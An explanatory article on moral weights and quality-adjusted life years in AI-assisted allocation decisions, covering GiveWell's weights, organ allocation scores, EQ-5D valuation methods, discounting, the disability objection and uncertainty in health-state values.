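# Errors in moral weights and AI decisions that trade quality-adjusted life years against other goods

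## Moral weights, QALYs and the choices AI systems make with them

Governments, hospitals and charities often choose between programmes that do different kinds of good. The same money might prevent a death from malaria, correct clubfoot in several children, or double the income of a few very poor households for a year. A moral weight is the number that sets how much one unit of an outcome counts in such a comparison. For health, a common unit is the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which combines how long people live with how healthy they are. AI systems now take part in these decisions, and the weights are uncertain. Simple arithmetic can show whether an error in a weight does serious harm or changes nothing.

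### Scores, weights and QALYs

An option can be written as a list of outcomes: so many deaths averted, so many years of schooling, so much extra income. Let *x*ᵢ stand for the amount of good *i* that an option yields, and *w*ᵢ for the moral weight of one unit of that good. The option's score is the sum of each amount times its weight:

S = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

The chooser then takes the option with the highest score.

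GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations to health and poverty programmes, publishes its moral weights (GiveWell, 2025). Doubling one person's consumption for a year counts as 1 unit, averting one year of healthy life lost to disability as 2.3, and saving the life of a five-year-old as 134. In one of its simplified examples, a malaria programme averts the deaths of 100 children aged about one, at 127 units each, for a total of 12,700. Another programme corrects 100 cases of clubfoot, and the benefit lasts 50 years. GiveWell rates the severity of clubfoot at 0.237, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, so the benefit comes to 100 × 50 × 0.237 × 2.3, or about 2,725 units. A full analysis would add other benefits, such as the higher incomes that surviving children may earn later.

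Only the ratios between weights matter. If GiveWell multiplied all its weights by ten, every score would grow tenfold and the ranking would stay the same. One good can therefore be given a weight of 1 and the others weighted relative to it. The ratio of two weights gives an exchange rate, the amount of one good that counts the same as one unit of another. On GiveWell's figures, saving a five-year-old counts the same as averting about 58 years of healthy life lost to disability (134 divided by 2.3).

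A QALY is one year of life in full health, or a longer time in worse health that people value the same. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, gives the example of two years at 50% of full health, which also make one QALY. NICE, the body that decides which treatments Britain's National Health Service will fund, explains that analysts calculate QALYs by estimating the years a patient has left after a treatment and weighting each year with a quality-of-life score. The total is a weighted sum, and researchers derive the weights, called health-state values, from the public's judgements about different states of health. An estimate of "300 QALYs" therefore includes value judgements before anyone compares it with schooling or money.

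### Where AI systems meet such choices

The plainest case is an allocation algorithm with published weights, such as the score that the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) in the United States uses to rank candidates for each donor lung. The maximum score is 100 points. According to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025), the score used to give up to 25 points for urgency (expected survival on the waiting list), 25 for expected survival after the transplant, 15 for traits such as blood type and height that make a suitable donor hard to find, 25 for being a child or a former living donor, and 10 for closeness to the donor hospital. In November 2025 the network's board voted to raise the share for closeness to 15 and shrink the other four in proportion. These are about as explicit as moral weights get, since a board can change them by resolution. *Can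 AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) describes computer systems that match kidney donors to patients and models that score the likely effect of a kidney transplant.

The same trade-offs arise when language models give advice. In KFF's poll *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had turned to AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Many health questions have a factual answer, but some depend on values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) mentions the choice between palliative care and aggressive treatment, and the choice between an involuntary psychiatric hold and discharge. Recommending the hold ranks the patient's safety above their liberty, at least in that case.

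Moral weights matter more directly when AI systems advise on spending. In the experiment behind *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a language model facilitated while groups of people divided real donations among charities, whose causes ranged from humanitarian aid in Sudan to rainforest protection. The people made the decisions, whereas an agent that controls a budget has more room to act on its own weights. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gives language-model agents 304 tasks with a stated budget and a price for each action, such as a call to a stronger model or to a human, but nobody's health is at stake. The simulation in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) is closer to healthcare allocation, because a language model repeatedly assigns tasks to members of a simulated community and has to balance the total return against an equal distribution. An agent in charge of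 a clinic's budget would have to limit its spending while also balancing the total benefit to patients against an equal distribution among them.

Eckersley writes in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that a system helping to allocate doctors' time, laboratory tests and money would have to trade off people's life span, quality of life and fertility, "implicitly or explicitly".

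### Explicit weights and weights inferred from choices

People who disagree with an explicit weight can dispute the number because it is written down. After the vote on lungs, the two directors of a transplant programme in Florida told OPTN in a public comment that the extra points for closeness could hurt older patients with fibrotic lung disease, who may depend on donors from farther away. Without the published percentages, they would have had little to object to. HRSA, the US agency that oversees OPTN, treats this visibility as a benefit in itself. Its *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), about a planned score for kidneys, lists among the expected effects that the transplant community will see how much weight each attribute carries.

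Most decision-makers don't publish their moral weights, but they still have them in the sense that their choices rank outcomes. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, a research report for GiveWell, makes this point about every policymaker, donor and foundation with limited resources. It also applies to language models, which have no table of moral weights for a user to look up.

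An observer can still infer the weight from a system's choices. Suppose a system could double the consumption of 20 people for a year, but instead funds a programme that yields 10 QALYs. It acts as though one such doubling is worth at most 0.5 QALYs. If it later passes over the same 10 QALYs to double the consumption of 50 people for a year, it acts as though a doubling is worth at least 0.2 QALYs. Together, the two choices put the weight between 0.2 and 0.5, and further choices would narrow the range.

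Chandak and colleagues used statistics to infer how models and physicians weigh four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. They wrote 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations, and labeled whether each recommendation promotes, violates or doesn't affect each value. They then fitted the weights that best predict which recommendation a model or a physician picks. They worked from choices because earlier research had found that language models, like physicians, often act against the values they profess.

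Inferred weights deserve some caution because they depend on the researcher's judgement of what was at stake in each choice. When eight physicians re-tagged the 50 dilemmas, pairs of them agreed on average 59% of the time, though most disagreements were over whether a value was involved at all and few were over its direction. A fitting procedure will also produce weights for a chooser that never weighed anything and followed a different rule.

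Training a system on human preferences still requires moral judgements, because someone has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that this approach only moves the moral judgements elsewhere, often into a learned model where they are hard to see.

### Four things that can go wrong

Baum and Slavkovik separate which features of a situation matter morally from how those features combine, whether through weights, principles or rules. For decisions that rest on a score, it helps to make a slightly finer distinction between four kinds of error: errors in the facts, the weights, the list of goods, and the rule that turns these into a choice.

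The amounts *x*ᵢ are empirical facts. To estimate how many deaths a malaria programme averts, GiveWell needs the death rate from malaria among young children in the area, the effect of the medicine on that rate, and the share of children who will receive the medicine and would otherwise have gone without. These may be hard to estimate, but more and better data would bring the estimates closer to the truth.

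Data alone will not settle the weights. A weight error is the difference between the weight a decision uses and the weight it should have used. This definition assumes that a correct weight exists, which is debatable. GiveWell believes that moral weights are ultimately subjective and acknowledges that there is no one correct approach. But it also calls its current approach unsatisfactory for lacking a clear rationale, and that complaint makes little sense unless some weights are better founded than others. Calculating the error requires only a standard to compare against, such as the weights that the people affected would choose or those that the system's owner would endorse after careful thought. People with different standards will disagree about the size of the error.

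An omitted good is something that matters but is left out of the calculation, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. GiveWell's weights cover mainly consumption, lives saved and years of disability. GiveWell expects them to miss part of the value of some programmes, such as the autonomy that women gain when a programme removes barriers to contraception. Similarly, POST notes that the questionnaire NICE recommends for QALYs misses many non-health benefits. Omissions are harder to catch in practice than other weight errors, because an analyst can test every weight in a spreadsheet and still miss them.

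Combining goods with a weighted sum treats the hundredth unit of a good as worth the same as the first, and it allows enough of any good to outweigh any other. Many people reason differently. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a kidney, and 10 of them applied thresholds or other non-linear treatments to the patients' features. AI models of moral judgement usually assume linear weights. In IDinsight's 2025 survey in Kenya, roughly a quarter of respondents said that no number of extra cash transfers would persuade them to give up saving one more child's life. IDinsight allows that these respondents may have held a firm moral conviction or may have refused to engage with the question, but taken at face value, their answer fits no finite weight.

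Language models can also depart from the weighted sum. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models a choice between two patients who needed the same treatment, one of whom had a habit, such as smoking or heavy drinking, that may have contributed to the illness. Most people favoured the patient without the habit. The models tended to choose at random, although they agreed that the patient with the habit was responsible for it. A weighted sum calls for a random choice only when the scores tie, so either responsibility had no weight in the models' allocation, or the models followed another rule, such as equal chances for all.

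Eckersley would go further and drop the single score for high-stakes decisions about human lives. Ethicists have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy a short list of strong moral intuitions at once. Eckersley concludes that AI systems making these decisions should explicitly represent uncertainty about their objectives.

An error in a system's factual estimates can lead to the same choices as an error in its moral weights, because the score uses only the product of each amount and its weight. For example, a system that underestimates the schooling from every programme by half will make the same choices as one that has the facts right but gives schooling half its proper weight. Anyone who infers weights from choices therefore has to know the system's estimates of the outcomes, or hold them fixed by stating the outcomes in the question.

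### The schooling example

A simple case isolates errors in the weights from the other three sources of error. An AI system can fund one of two programmes. Option A yields 300 QALYs, and option B yields 200 QALYs and 500 extra years of schooling. A QALY has a weight of 1. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that the correct weight for a year of schooling is 0.25. Suppose also that the outcome figures are exact, nothing else of value is at stake, and the weighted sum is the right rule. The only mistake the system can then make is to give schooling the wrong weight.

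To assess that mistake, we need to know whether it changes the choice and, if so, how large the loss is. The loss, also called regret, is the value of the best option minus the value of the option the system chose, both measured with the correct weights. The system's own scores cannot show the loss, because they contain the same error. Even a large error may cause no loss, for example if the system gives schooling a badly wrong weight but still funds the better programme.

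## How a QALY estimate is made

The schooling example treated 300 QALYs as an exact figure, but a real estimate takes four steps. Patients describe their health in a questionnaire, and members of the public judge how good or bad various states of health would be. Statisticians extend those judgements to every state the questionnaire can describe, and analysts multiply the resulting values by the time spent in each state. Each step involves choices that could reasonably have been made differently.

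### Describing health

For adults, NICE prefers the EQ-5D. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) describes it as one of the most widely used measures of its kind in the world. It has one question for each of five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities such as work or housework, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The original version dates from 1990, according to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), and offers three answers to each question: no problems, some problems and extreme problems. A 2009 version offers five: no problems, slight problems, moderate problems, severe problems, and extreme problems or being unable to do the activity.

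The answers form a five-digit profile. A person with slight problems walking and no other problems has the profile 21111. Full health is 11111, and the worst state on the five-level version is 55555. The three-level version has 3⁵ = 243 possible states, and the five-level version has 5⁵ = 3,125. The five-level version seems to detect milder problems. In the Health Survey for England, 59.6% of adults reported full health on the three-level version in 2014, compared with 44.6% on the five-level version in 2017. Some of that drop may be a real change in health, since the two surveys questioned different people.

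*Is the QALY Fit for Purpose?* (Browne, Cryer and Stevens, 2021) lists sight, hearing, cognition, energy, incontinence and sexual functioning among the things that the EQ-5D's five questions do not measure directly. A cataract operation can still raise a patient's score if the patient walks more confidently or worries less afterwards, but the score omits any benefit that changes none of the five answers. Questionnaires for a single group of conditions omit less. The ReQoL Utility Index, for instance, covers mental health, and people with mental health conditions helped to shape its questions. Browne and colleagues favour such questionnaires, but acknowledge one advantage of the EQ-5D, which is that it allows comparisons across diseases. This matters a lot to anyone who has to divide one budget between cataract surgery and treatment for depression.

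### Asking people to value states

A profile describes a person's health but doesn't measure how good or bad it is. Everyone can agree that 21111 is better than 31111, but whether moderate trouble walking is better or worse than moderate pain depends on what people care about. Researchers therefore ask the public to value health states, most often through a method called time trade-off.

The interviewer describes a health state and asks a person to compare two imaginary lives. In one, the person lives for 10 years in that state and then dies. In the other, the person lives for a shorter time in full health and then dies. The interviewer varies the shorter time until the person finds the two lives equally good. Suppose that happens at 7 years. If a year in full health has a value of 1 and a year in the state has a value of *v*, then 10*v* = 7, so *v* = 0.7. A person who would give up only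 six months of the 10 years to be in full health gives the state a value of 0.95.

This procedure breaks down when somebody would rather die at once than spend 10 years in the state. Even zero years in full health is then better than the alternative, so no trade can make the two lives equal. The remedy is to put 10 years of full health in front of the bad ones, which gives the person something to trade. One life now consists of 10 healthy years followed by 10 years in the state, and the other consists of *x* healthy years. When the person finds them equally good:

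10 + 10*v* = *x*, so *v* = (*x* − 10) / 10

Someone who settles on 4 years would give up six healthy years to avoid the bad ones, so the state gets a value of −0.6. The lowest possible answer, *x* = 0, gives −1. That floor comes from the interview's design. With 20 healthy years to trade away, the same formula would allow values down to −2.

Researchers call the combination of the two procedures composite time trade-off. According to *Introducing the composite time trade-off*, it avoids the arbitrary rescaling of answers that an older method required for states worse than dead. The 121 people who tried it understood the task, and their average values for ten states were in the expected order. But many answers for severe states were exactly 0 or −1, so some people may have been expressing a general attitude to very bad health instead of weighing each state.

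The standard gamble uses risk in place of time. The person chooses between living in the state for certain and a gamble with probability *p* of full health and probability 1 − *p* of immediate death. If the two seem equally good at *p* = 0.7, the state's value is 0.7. One drawback is that people who dislike risk will demand a higher *p*, which raises the value they give the state whatever they think of it.

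In a discrete choice experiment, people say which of two states is better. These questions are easier, and the answers across many pairs show how far apart the states are relative to one another. *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets* explains that the resulting values lie on a latent scale, which has no natural zero. Researchers need further information, such as time trade-off answers, to find the point on the scale that is as bad as being dead.

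### From 102 states to 3,125

Interviewing people about all 3,125 health states would be impractical. The survey planned in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) would cover 102 of them, about 3%. The researchers took 86 from an international protocol and added 16 that had improved predictions in an Indian study. Each participant would value ten states, including a mild one and the worst one.

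The finished study, *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), is based on interviews with 1,200 adults between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video call. Under the protocol, participants practised on a few states, including life with a wheelchair, before valuing ten states for the study. They then saw those ten states ranked by their answers and could mark any value they would reconsider, and the researchers excluded the marked values. The researchers also monitored the interviewers. For example, they counted a session as faulty if the participant finished the ten tasks in under five minutes. If 40% of an interviewer's sessions had faults of this sort, the protocol required the team to discard that interviewer's data and retrain the interviewer.

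The next step is to fit a statistical model to the answers. It starts from 1, the value of full health, and subtracts an amount for each dimension:

*v* = 1 − *d*(mobility) − *d*(self-care) − *d*(activities) − *d*(pain) − *d*(anxiety)

Each *d*, or decrement, depends on the level of the answer and is zero for "no problems". Each of the five dimensions has four other levels, so there are 20 decrements to estimate. *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK* (2024) cites research suggesting that this takes about 1,000 people, because each interview yields little information. The decrements give a value for each of the 3,125 states, including the 3,023 that no participant considered, and the complete table of these values is called the value set.

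The UK value set is based on a random-effects Tobit model. The Tobit part treats an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower", because the interview didn't allow lower answers. Taking those answers literally would value the most severe states more highly than participants did. The random-effects part accounts for the fact that one person's ten answers are related. Someone who hates the idea of giving up any life will value all ten states highly, so the model includes a personal term that shifts all of that person's answers up or down together. According to the study's published summary, no single model can handle every feature of time trade-off data at once.

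Simple subtraction also implies that severe pain takes away the same amount whether or not the person can walk. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) describes one exception in the older UK value set for the three-level questionnaire, which took a further 0.269 off any state with an extreme problem on at least one dimension. This applied to 211 of the 243 states. Rowen and colleagues planned to test a similar term and keep it only if it improved the model. They ruled out a separate adjustment for every combination of problems because estimating them all would have required an unmanageable number of states.

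In the new value set the worst state, 55555, has a value of −0.567, close to the −0.594 of the old one, so its decrements add up to 1.567. Pain is still the biggest concern overall, according to *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from the research organisation the Office of Health Economics (OHE). Anxiety, depression and usual activities now matter relatively more, and mobility and self-care matter less. OHE points out that the questionnaire and the interview method also changed, so the shift may not be due only to thirty years of changing attitudes to mental health.

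The choice of method can greatly affect the estimate. *Valuing health‐related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017) had already reported a five-level value set for England, based on 996 interviews that combined time trade-off with discrete choice. It valued 55555 at −0.285. NICE declined to recommend this set after independent reviewers criticised the data and the modelling. The set's creators partly rejected those criticisms. NICE adopted the new UK value set for its standard analyses from 27 August 2026.

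### From values to QALYs gained

Suppose a patient with a chronic illness can expect to live 5 years with a new treatment and 3 years without it. On the treatment, the patient reports slight problems with mobility and usual activities, no problems with self-care, and moderate pain and anxiety, which gives the profile 21233. This example uses invented decrements, chosen for simple arithmetic, of 0.05 for each slight problem and 0.10 for each moderate one. The value is therefore 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 − 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.7. Without the treatment, the answers are the same except that the pain is severe, with a decrement of 0.20, so the value is 0.6.

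The treatment yields 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 QALYs, and the alternative yields 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, so the treatment gains 1.7 QALYs. Two extra years of life at 0.7 contribute 1.4 of these, and milder pain during the three years the patient would have lived anyway contributes the other 0.3.

Analysts usually also discount, which means counting later QALYs for less. If *v*ₜ is the value of the patient's health in year *t* and *r* is the annual discount rate, the total is:

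QALYs = Σ *v*ₜ / (1 + *r*)ᵗ⁻¹

At an annual discount rate of 3.5%, the first year counts in full, the second counts as 0.966 of a year and the fifth as 0.871. Five years therefore count as 4.67 and three years as 2.90.

| | With treatment | Without treatment | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 5 | 3 | |
| Health-state value | 0.7 | 0.6 | |
| QALYs, no discounting | 3.50 | 1.80 | 1.70 |
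| QALYs, discounted at 3.5% | 3.27 | 1.74 | 1.53 |

Discounting removes a tenth of the gain here, and far more when the benefits are decades away. A QALY 50 years from now counts as 0.18 of a QALY today. Such long horizons are fairly common. Biz and colleagues examined 39 NICE decisions, nearly all about chronic conditions. The calculations covered periods from 10 years to a lifetime, with one covering 80 years.

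The usual argument for discounting health is that governments already discount costs. If they discounted only costs, postponing a programme would always make it look like better value, because its discounted cost would fall while its health benefit stayed the same. Critics reply that a year of good health is worth no less to a person if it comes later. Either way, the discount rate acts as a moral weight on time, and it can be wrong in the same way as any other weight.

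Dividing a treatment's extra cost by its extra QALYs gives the cost per QALY gained, which NICE uses to judge value for money. If the treatment in the example costs £30,000 more than the alternative, all of it paid at the start, each QALY gained costs about £17,600 without discounting and £19,600 with it.

No patient experiences what both columns of the table describe, so analysts combine trial results with projections. In most of the cases that Biz and colleagues studied, the health-state values came mainly from the treatment's own trials, sometimes through a formula that converts answers from a different questionnaire into EQ-5D values. Analysts accounted for how side effects changed quality of life in 24 of the 39 cases, and adjusted for the health of the general population at the patients' age in 28. The age adjustment matters over long periods because, on Cheng and colleagues' figures,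 the average value among English adults falls from 0.934 at ages 16–24 to 0.812 from age 75.

Global health programmes often use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY) instead, which measures health lost. To calculate DALYs, researchers multiply the years lived with a condition by a severity weight, such as 0.237 for clubfoot, and add the years of life lost to early death. A programme's benefit is therefore counted in DALYs averted rather than QALYs gained.

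### What the calculation assumes

Participants think about 10 years in a state, but analysts apply their answers to any length of time, from a week of side effects to forty years of diabetes. This is valid only if value is proportional to time, so that a person who would swap 10 years in a state for 7 healthy years would also swap 10 weeks in it for 7 healthy weeks. That seems doubtful for both short and long periods. Many people would put up with a fortnight of severe pain without giving up a day of life, but might find the same pain unbearable over decades. Others adapt to an illness, so their tenth year with it is better than their first.

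The sum also ignores the order of the years. Without discounting, a year at 0.4 followed by a year at 0.8 makes 1.2 QALYs, and so does the reverse, although most people would presumably rather recover than decline. The method for states worse than dead depends on the same assumption, because it subtracts the 10 healthy years as if they had no effect on how bad the following 10 would be.

Time trade-off also assumes that people don't mind when their healthy years come. The years they give up are always the last ones, so someone who cares less about the distant future will give up more of them. If a participant discounts the future at 3.5% a year, an answer of 7 years out of 10 implies a value of about 0.74 for the state, not the 0.70 given by the standard formula. An analyst who then discounts the resulting QALYs partly double-counts the participant's time preference.

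The remaining assumption is that a QALY counts the same whoever gains it. The interviews cannot establish this because participants consider their own health, as OHE stresses, and do not say which patients a health service should put first. Each participant's scale runs from their own death to their own full health. Averaging the answers and adding up QALYs across patients treats a healthy year as equally valuable in every life. This is an attractive ethical position, but the data neither support nor contradict it. Cheng and colleagues note that recent critics have questioned whether such interviews can justify comparisons between people at all.

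Many people reject strict equality between patients when researchers ask them about priorities. Browne and colleagues cite studies in which the public preferred to help patients who were younger, sicker or in more urgent need. NICE also gives extra weight to QALYs gained by people with severe conditions.

### The disability objection

A method that counts every QALY equally can still give some people's years of life less weight than others'. Browne and colleagues, whose paper was supported by a coalition that includes patients and people with disabilities, give the example of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. In one economic model, the stage at which patients have recently lost the ability to walk had a value of 0.21. A drug that gave a patient 10 more years at that stage would yield 2.1 QALYs, while 10 more years for someone in full health would yield 10. A health service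 with a fixed limit on the cost per QALY would therefore pay about a fifth as much for the Duchenne patient's 10 years, even though that patient may want to go on living just as much as anyone else.

Defenders of the QALY can answer that QALYs are used to value states of health, not to rank people. Relief from a given amount of pain counts the same whether or not the patient is disabled. Patients who start at a lower value also have more to gain. Raising the Duchenne patient from 0.21 to 0.73, the highest value in that model, would gain 5.2 QALYs over 10 years, whereas a patient who starts at 0.73 could gain at most 2.7. This is a good answer where a treatment can improve the condition, but it doesn't address the case of people whose condition is permanent and who need a treatment to stay alive.

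Another response is to question the 0.21. Members of the public who have never lived with a disability may imagine it as worse than it is, and people who do live with it might give a higher value. But if *v* is the value of a year with the condition, ten extra years of life with it yield 10*v* QALYs, and a complete cure for 10 years yields 10(1 − *v*). The two always add up to 10, so any change that makes the patients' survival count for more makes curing them count for less. NICE has run into this problem in practice, and acknowledges that its new value set could disadvantage some people with chronic and disabling conditions, because treatments that improve their quality of life may now look like worse value for money.

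One way to avoid this problem is to stop using one number for both purposes. Under the "equal value of life" approach, every added year of life counts the same regardless of the patient's health, and quality of life matters only in the years the patient would have lived anyway. The Duchenne patient's extra decade then counts as much as anyone's. Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this method undervalues treatments that both lengthen and improve life. If one drug gives a patient 10 more years in good health and another gives the same patient 10 more years in severe pain, the added years count equally, even though the patient would clearly prefer the first drug. A later proposal, "health years in total", counts both added years and improvements in quality, but separately. Browne and colleagues judge that it reduces the unfairness without removing it. They see more promise in methods that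 keep a measure of health and put explicit weights on who benefits, which again raises the question of how large those weights should be.

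## How uncertain QALY estimates are

Value sets usually give health-state values without a margin of error. Devlin, Abangma and colleagues, in *Uncertainty Around HRQoL Values Is Under-Reported*, list 16 sources of uncertainty behind these values, from respondents' mistakes to the choice of statistical model. They judge that publications rarely report 13 of the 16. Researchers have measured several of these sources, with sizes from 0.01 to about 0.3.

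### Sampling error

If researchers had interviewed different people, they would have estimated slightly different decrements. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next, and the true figure should lie within about two standard errors of the estimate 95% of the time. A state's value combines several decrements, so its standard error depends on the error in each one and on whether those errors tend to go in the same direction. Let *x* be a list of ones and zeros that marks which of the model's terms apply to the state, and let Σ be the table of the terms' variances and covariances. Then:

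SE = √(*x*ᵀΣ*x*)

*Reporting uncertainty as standard errors around point estimates of values* (Devlin, Abangma and colleagues, 2023) gives standard errors for all 243 states in the older UK value set. State 11112, for example, means some anxiety or depression and no other problems. Two terms apply to it, one for having any problem at all and one for anxiety or depression. Their variances are 0.0000607 and 0.0000281, and their covariance, which counts twice, is −0.0000103. The total is 0.0000682, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.008. The state's value of 0.848 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.86. The other states have similar standard errors, from 0.008 to 0.012. The estimates are this precise because the sample had almost 3,000 people, but the precision holds only if the model has the right form.

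Smaller surveys leave more room for error. *The Importance of Accounting for Parameter Uncertainty in SF-6D Value Sets* (Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues, 2020) examines a questionnaire that describes 18,000 possible health states using six dimensions. Its UK value set comes from 611 people, who valued 249 of the states by standard gamble. The researchers refitted the model and drew 10,000 sets of decrements compatible with the survey data, then used the spread in each state's values to measure uncertainty. The 95% interval was 0.09 wide on average, and 0.15 when they also allowed for the model having the wrong form.

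Even these wider intervals contained only 54% of the average values respondents gave. Some of the misses probably reflect noise in those averages, since only about 14 people valued each state.

Kharroubi and colleagues then applied this uncertainty to a typical use of the value set, estimating the average health of a population in Hong Kong. Treating the value set as exact gave a standard error of 0.0004, while allowing for uncertain decrements gave 0.0017, so the usual method understated the error by 79%. Including uncertainty about the model's form raised the understatement to 86%. These percentages are large mainly because a survey of thousands of people leaves very little other error. Even the largest standard error was only 0.013, which puts the estimated average within about 0.025 of the true one.

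The form of the model may matter more than the sample size. Pullenayegum, Chan and Xie (2016), in *Quantifying Parameter Uncertainty in EQ-5D-3L Value Sets*, found that sampling error in the decrements explained 16% of the prediction error in the US value set. The other 84% arose because a simple formula cannot reproduce people's views of every combination of problems. Interviewing more people about the same states would reduce only the sampling error.

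### Methods and questionnaires

Different valuation methods can also give the same health state different values. In *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, Balázs and Brodszky (2026) reviewed 12 studies that made 28 comparisons between time trade-off and other methods. In the eight comparisons with a standard gamble or a simple rating from 0 to 100, the average difference was −0.01. The heterogeneity, meaning the standard deviation of the true differences between studies, was 0.04. In the 20 comparisons with a questionnaire scored with a value set, the average difference was also close to zero, but the heterogeneity was 0.13.

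The averages are near zero because large differences in opposite directions offset each other. With a heterogeneity of 0.13, about a third of comparisons should differ by more than 0.13 in one direction or the other. For example, Iranian patients with colorectal cancer valued their own health at 0.42 on average by time trade-off, but their average EQ-5D-5L score was 0.72. Some of the variation comes from whose preferences were measured, since people valued their own health by time trade-off in 11 of the 12 studies, whereas the questionnaire scores usually reflected the general public's preferences. Balázs and Brodszky tested whether five features of the studies, such as the use of interviews, explained the variation, and none clearly did.

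Different questionnaires also give different scores for the same people. In one of the reviewed studies, 120 Hungarian adults with chronic skin conditions filled in three questionnaires, and the researchers scored all three with US value sets. The average was 0.79 on the EQ-5D-5L, 0.76 on the SF-6D and 0.47 on PROPr, a newer American measure. A treatment that gave these people an extra year of life in their current health would therefore gain 68% more QALYs on the EQ-5D-5L than on PROPr.

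Two methods of estimating QALY weights can give similar averages but very different values for individual patients. Among 765 Hungarian patients with skin diseases, time trade-off and the EQ-5D-5L differed by only 0.016 on average, but for a single patient the difference could plausibly be anything from −0.55 to 0.58.

### Patients, countries and decades

The public often gives an illness a lower value than people who have lived with it do. *Differences in health state valuation for small, low-risk thyroid cancer* (2025) compared how 70 members of the US public and 72 thyroid cancer survivors valued the same ten health state descriptions. The public's values were lower for all ten, by an average of 0.044 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.08) after adjustment for age, sex and income. At that average, the public would give up about five more months out of ten years of life to avoid the disease than survivors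 would. The researchers had planned for 94 people per group but stopped early once the difference was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

Patients don't always give higher values than the public. The same paper cites a comparison in which the public valued general health states more highly than cancer patients did, especially the worst states. It also cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies, which found no difference when both groups valued hypothetical descriptions, but higher values from patients when they rated their own health. A single correction for "the public's bias" would therefore be wrong in some cases.

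Health preferences vary far more within demographic groups than between them. *Enhancing Patient Participation in Co-Productive Decision-Making With Personal Value Sets* (Dowie, 2026) quotes a UK study in which characteristics such as age, parenthood and religion together explained only 8% of the variation in these preferences. An average may therefore be a poor guide to what one patient wants, even when it is a good basis for a national budget.

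Countries disagree most about severe problems. Jonker (2024), in *The impact of demographic change on value set validity and obsolescence*, re-analysed three older surveys and found that extreme pain lowered a health state's value by 0.47 in the UK, 0.36 in the United States and 0.18 in Japan. The worst mobility problems lowered it by 0.43 in Japan and 0.34 in the other two countries, so Japanese respondents were not simply more tolerant of poor health.

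These differences can change which patients seem healthiest. *Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* (Schouten, Frederix and colleagues, 2026) applied several countries' value sets to the same answers from two international trials. One trial tested an exercise programme for 357 people with advanced breast cancer. Its Polish patients had the second-lowest average of six countries when everyone was scored with the German value set, but the highest when each country's patients were scored with their own country's set. Across the whole trial, the average value ranged from 0.762 with the Dutch set to 0.889 with the Polish one.

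Value sets also go out of date, though not because populations age. When Jonker reweighted the three surveys to match the populations of 2022, no decrement changed by more than 0.01. A larger change was plausible because the systematic review *Preferences for health-related quality of life* cites UK and US studies in which older respondents gave lower values, and in Japan the share of adults aged 75 or over rose from about 8% in 1998 to 19% in 2022. The calculation assumes that people of a given age and sex still think as they did when surveyed. If attitudes to mental illness have changed, for example, the true change in values would be larger.

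### Uncertainty in the facts

A QALY estimate can also be wrong about what the treatment does. Schouten and colleagues used a second trial, which compared two forms of dialysis in 1,360 people with kidney failure. For both trials, they calculated how much the QALY gain varied between value sets and how uncertain it was when they used the value set from each patient's own country. They also projected the dialysis results over patients' lifetimes.

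| | QALY gain across value sets | 95% interval with national value sets |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise, 9 months | 0.013 to 0.020 | −0.010 to 0.044 |
| Dialysis, 2 years | 0.045 to 0.058 | 0.004 to 0.090 |
| Dialysis, lifetime | 0.875 to 0.980 | 0.078 to 1.812 |

In every row, the interval is at least six times as wide as the range across value sets. Missing data added some uncertainty too. About 24% of the questionnaire data in the dialysis trial was missing, and different ways of filling the gaps changed the difference in health-state value between the two groups by 0.003 on average. Switching value sets changed it by 0.008.

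The lifetime gain from the new form of dialysis is about 20 times the two-year gain, so about 95% of it comes after the period the trial observed. Projections beyond a trial depend heavily on assumptions. Suppose that after a two-year trial 80% of treated patients are alive, compared with 70% of untreated patients. If both groups' death rates stay constant for life, treated patients will live 3.4 years longer on average. If the treatment stops working after two years and both groups then die at the untreated patients' rate, the gain is only 0.7 years. Both assumptions fit the trial results exactly. With a health-state value of 0.7, they imply gains of 2.3 and 0.5 QALYs. Raising that value to 0.8, a large change by the standards of a good survey, would increase the larger figure only to 2.7.

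Reported intervals can miss uncertainty about which survival model to use. Analysts usually have a computer draw the uncertain inputs at random at least 1,000 times and recalculate the result each time. Pollard, Latimer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting small differences in health utilities and incremental QALYS* that this covers uncertainty about the numbers in the chosen model but not about the choice of model. Analysts have to explore that choice by rerunning the calculation with other models.

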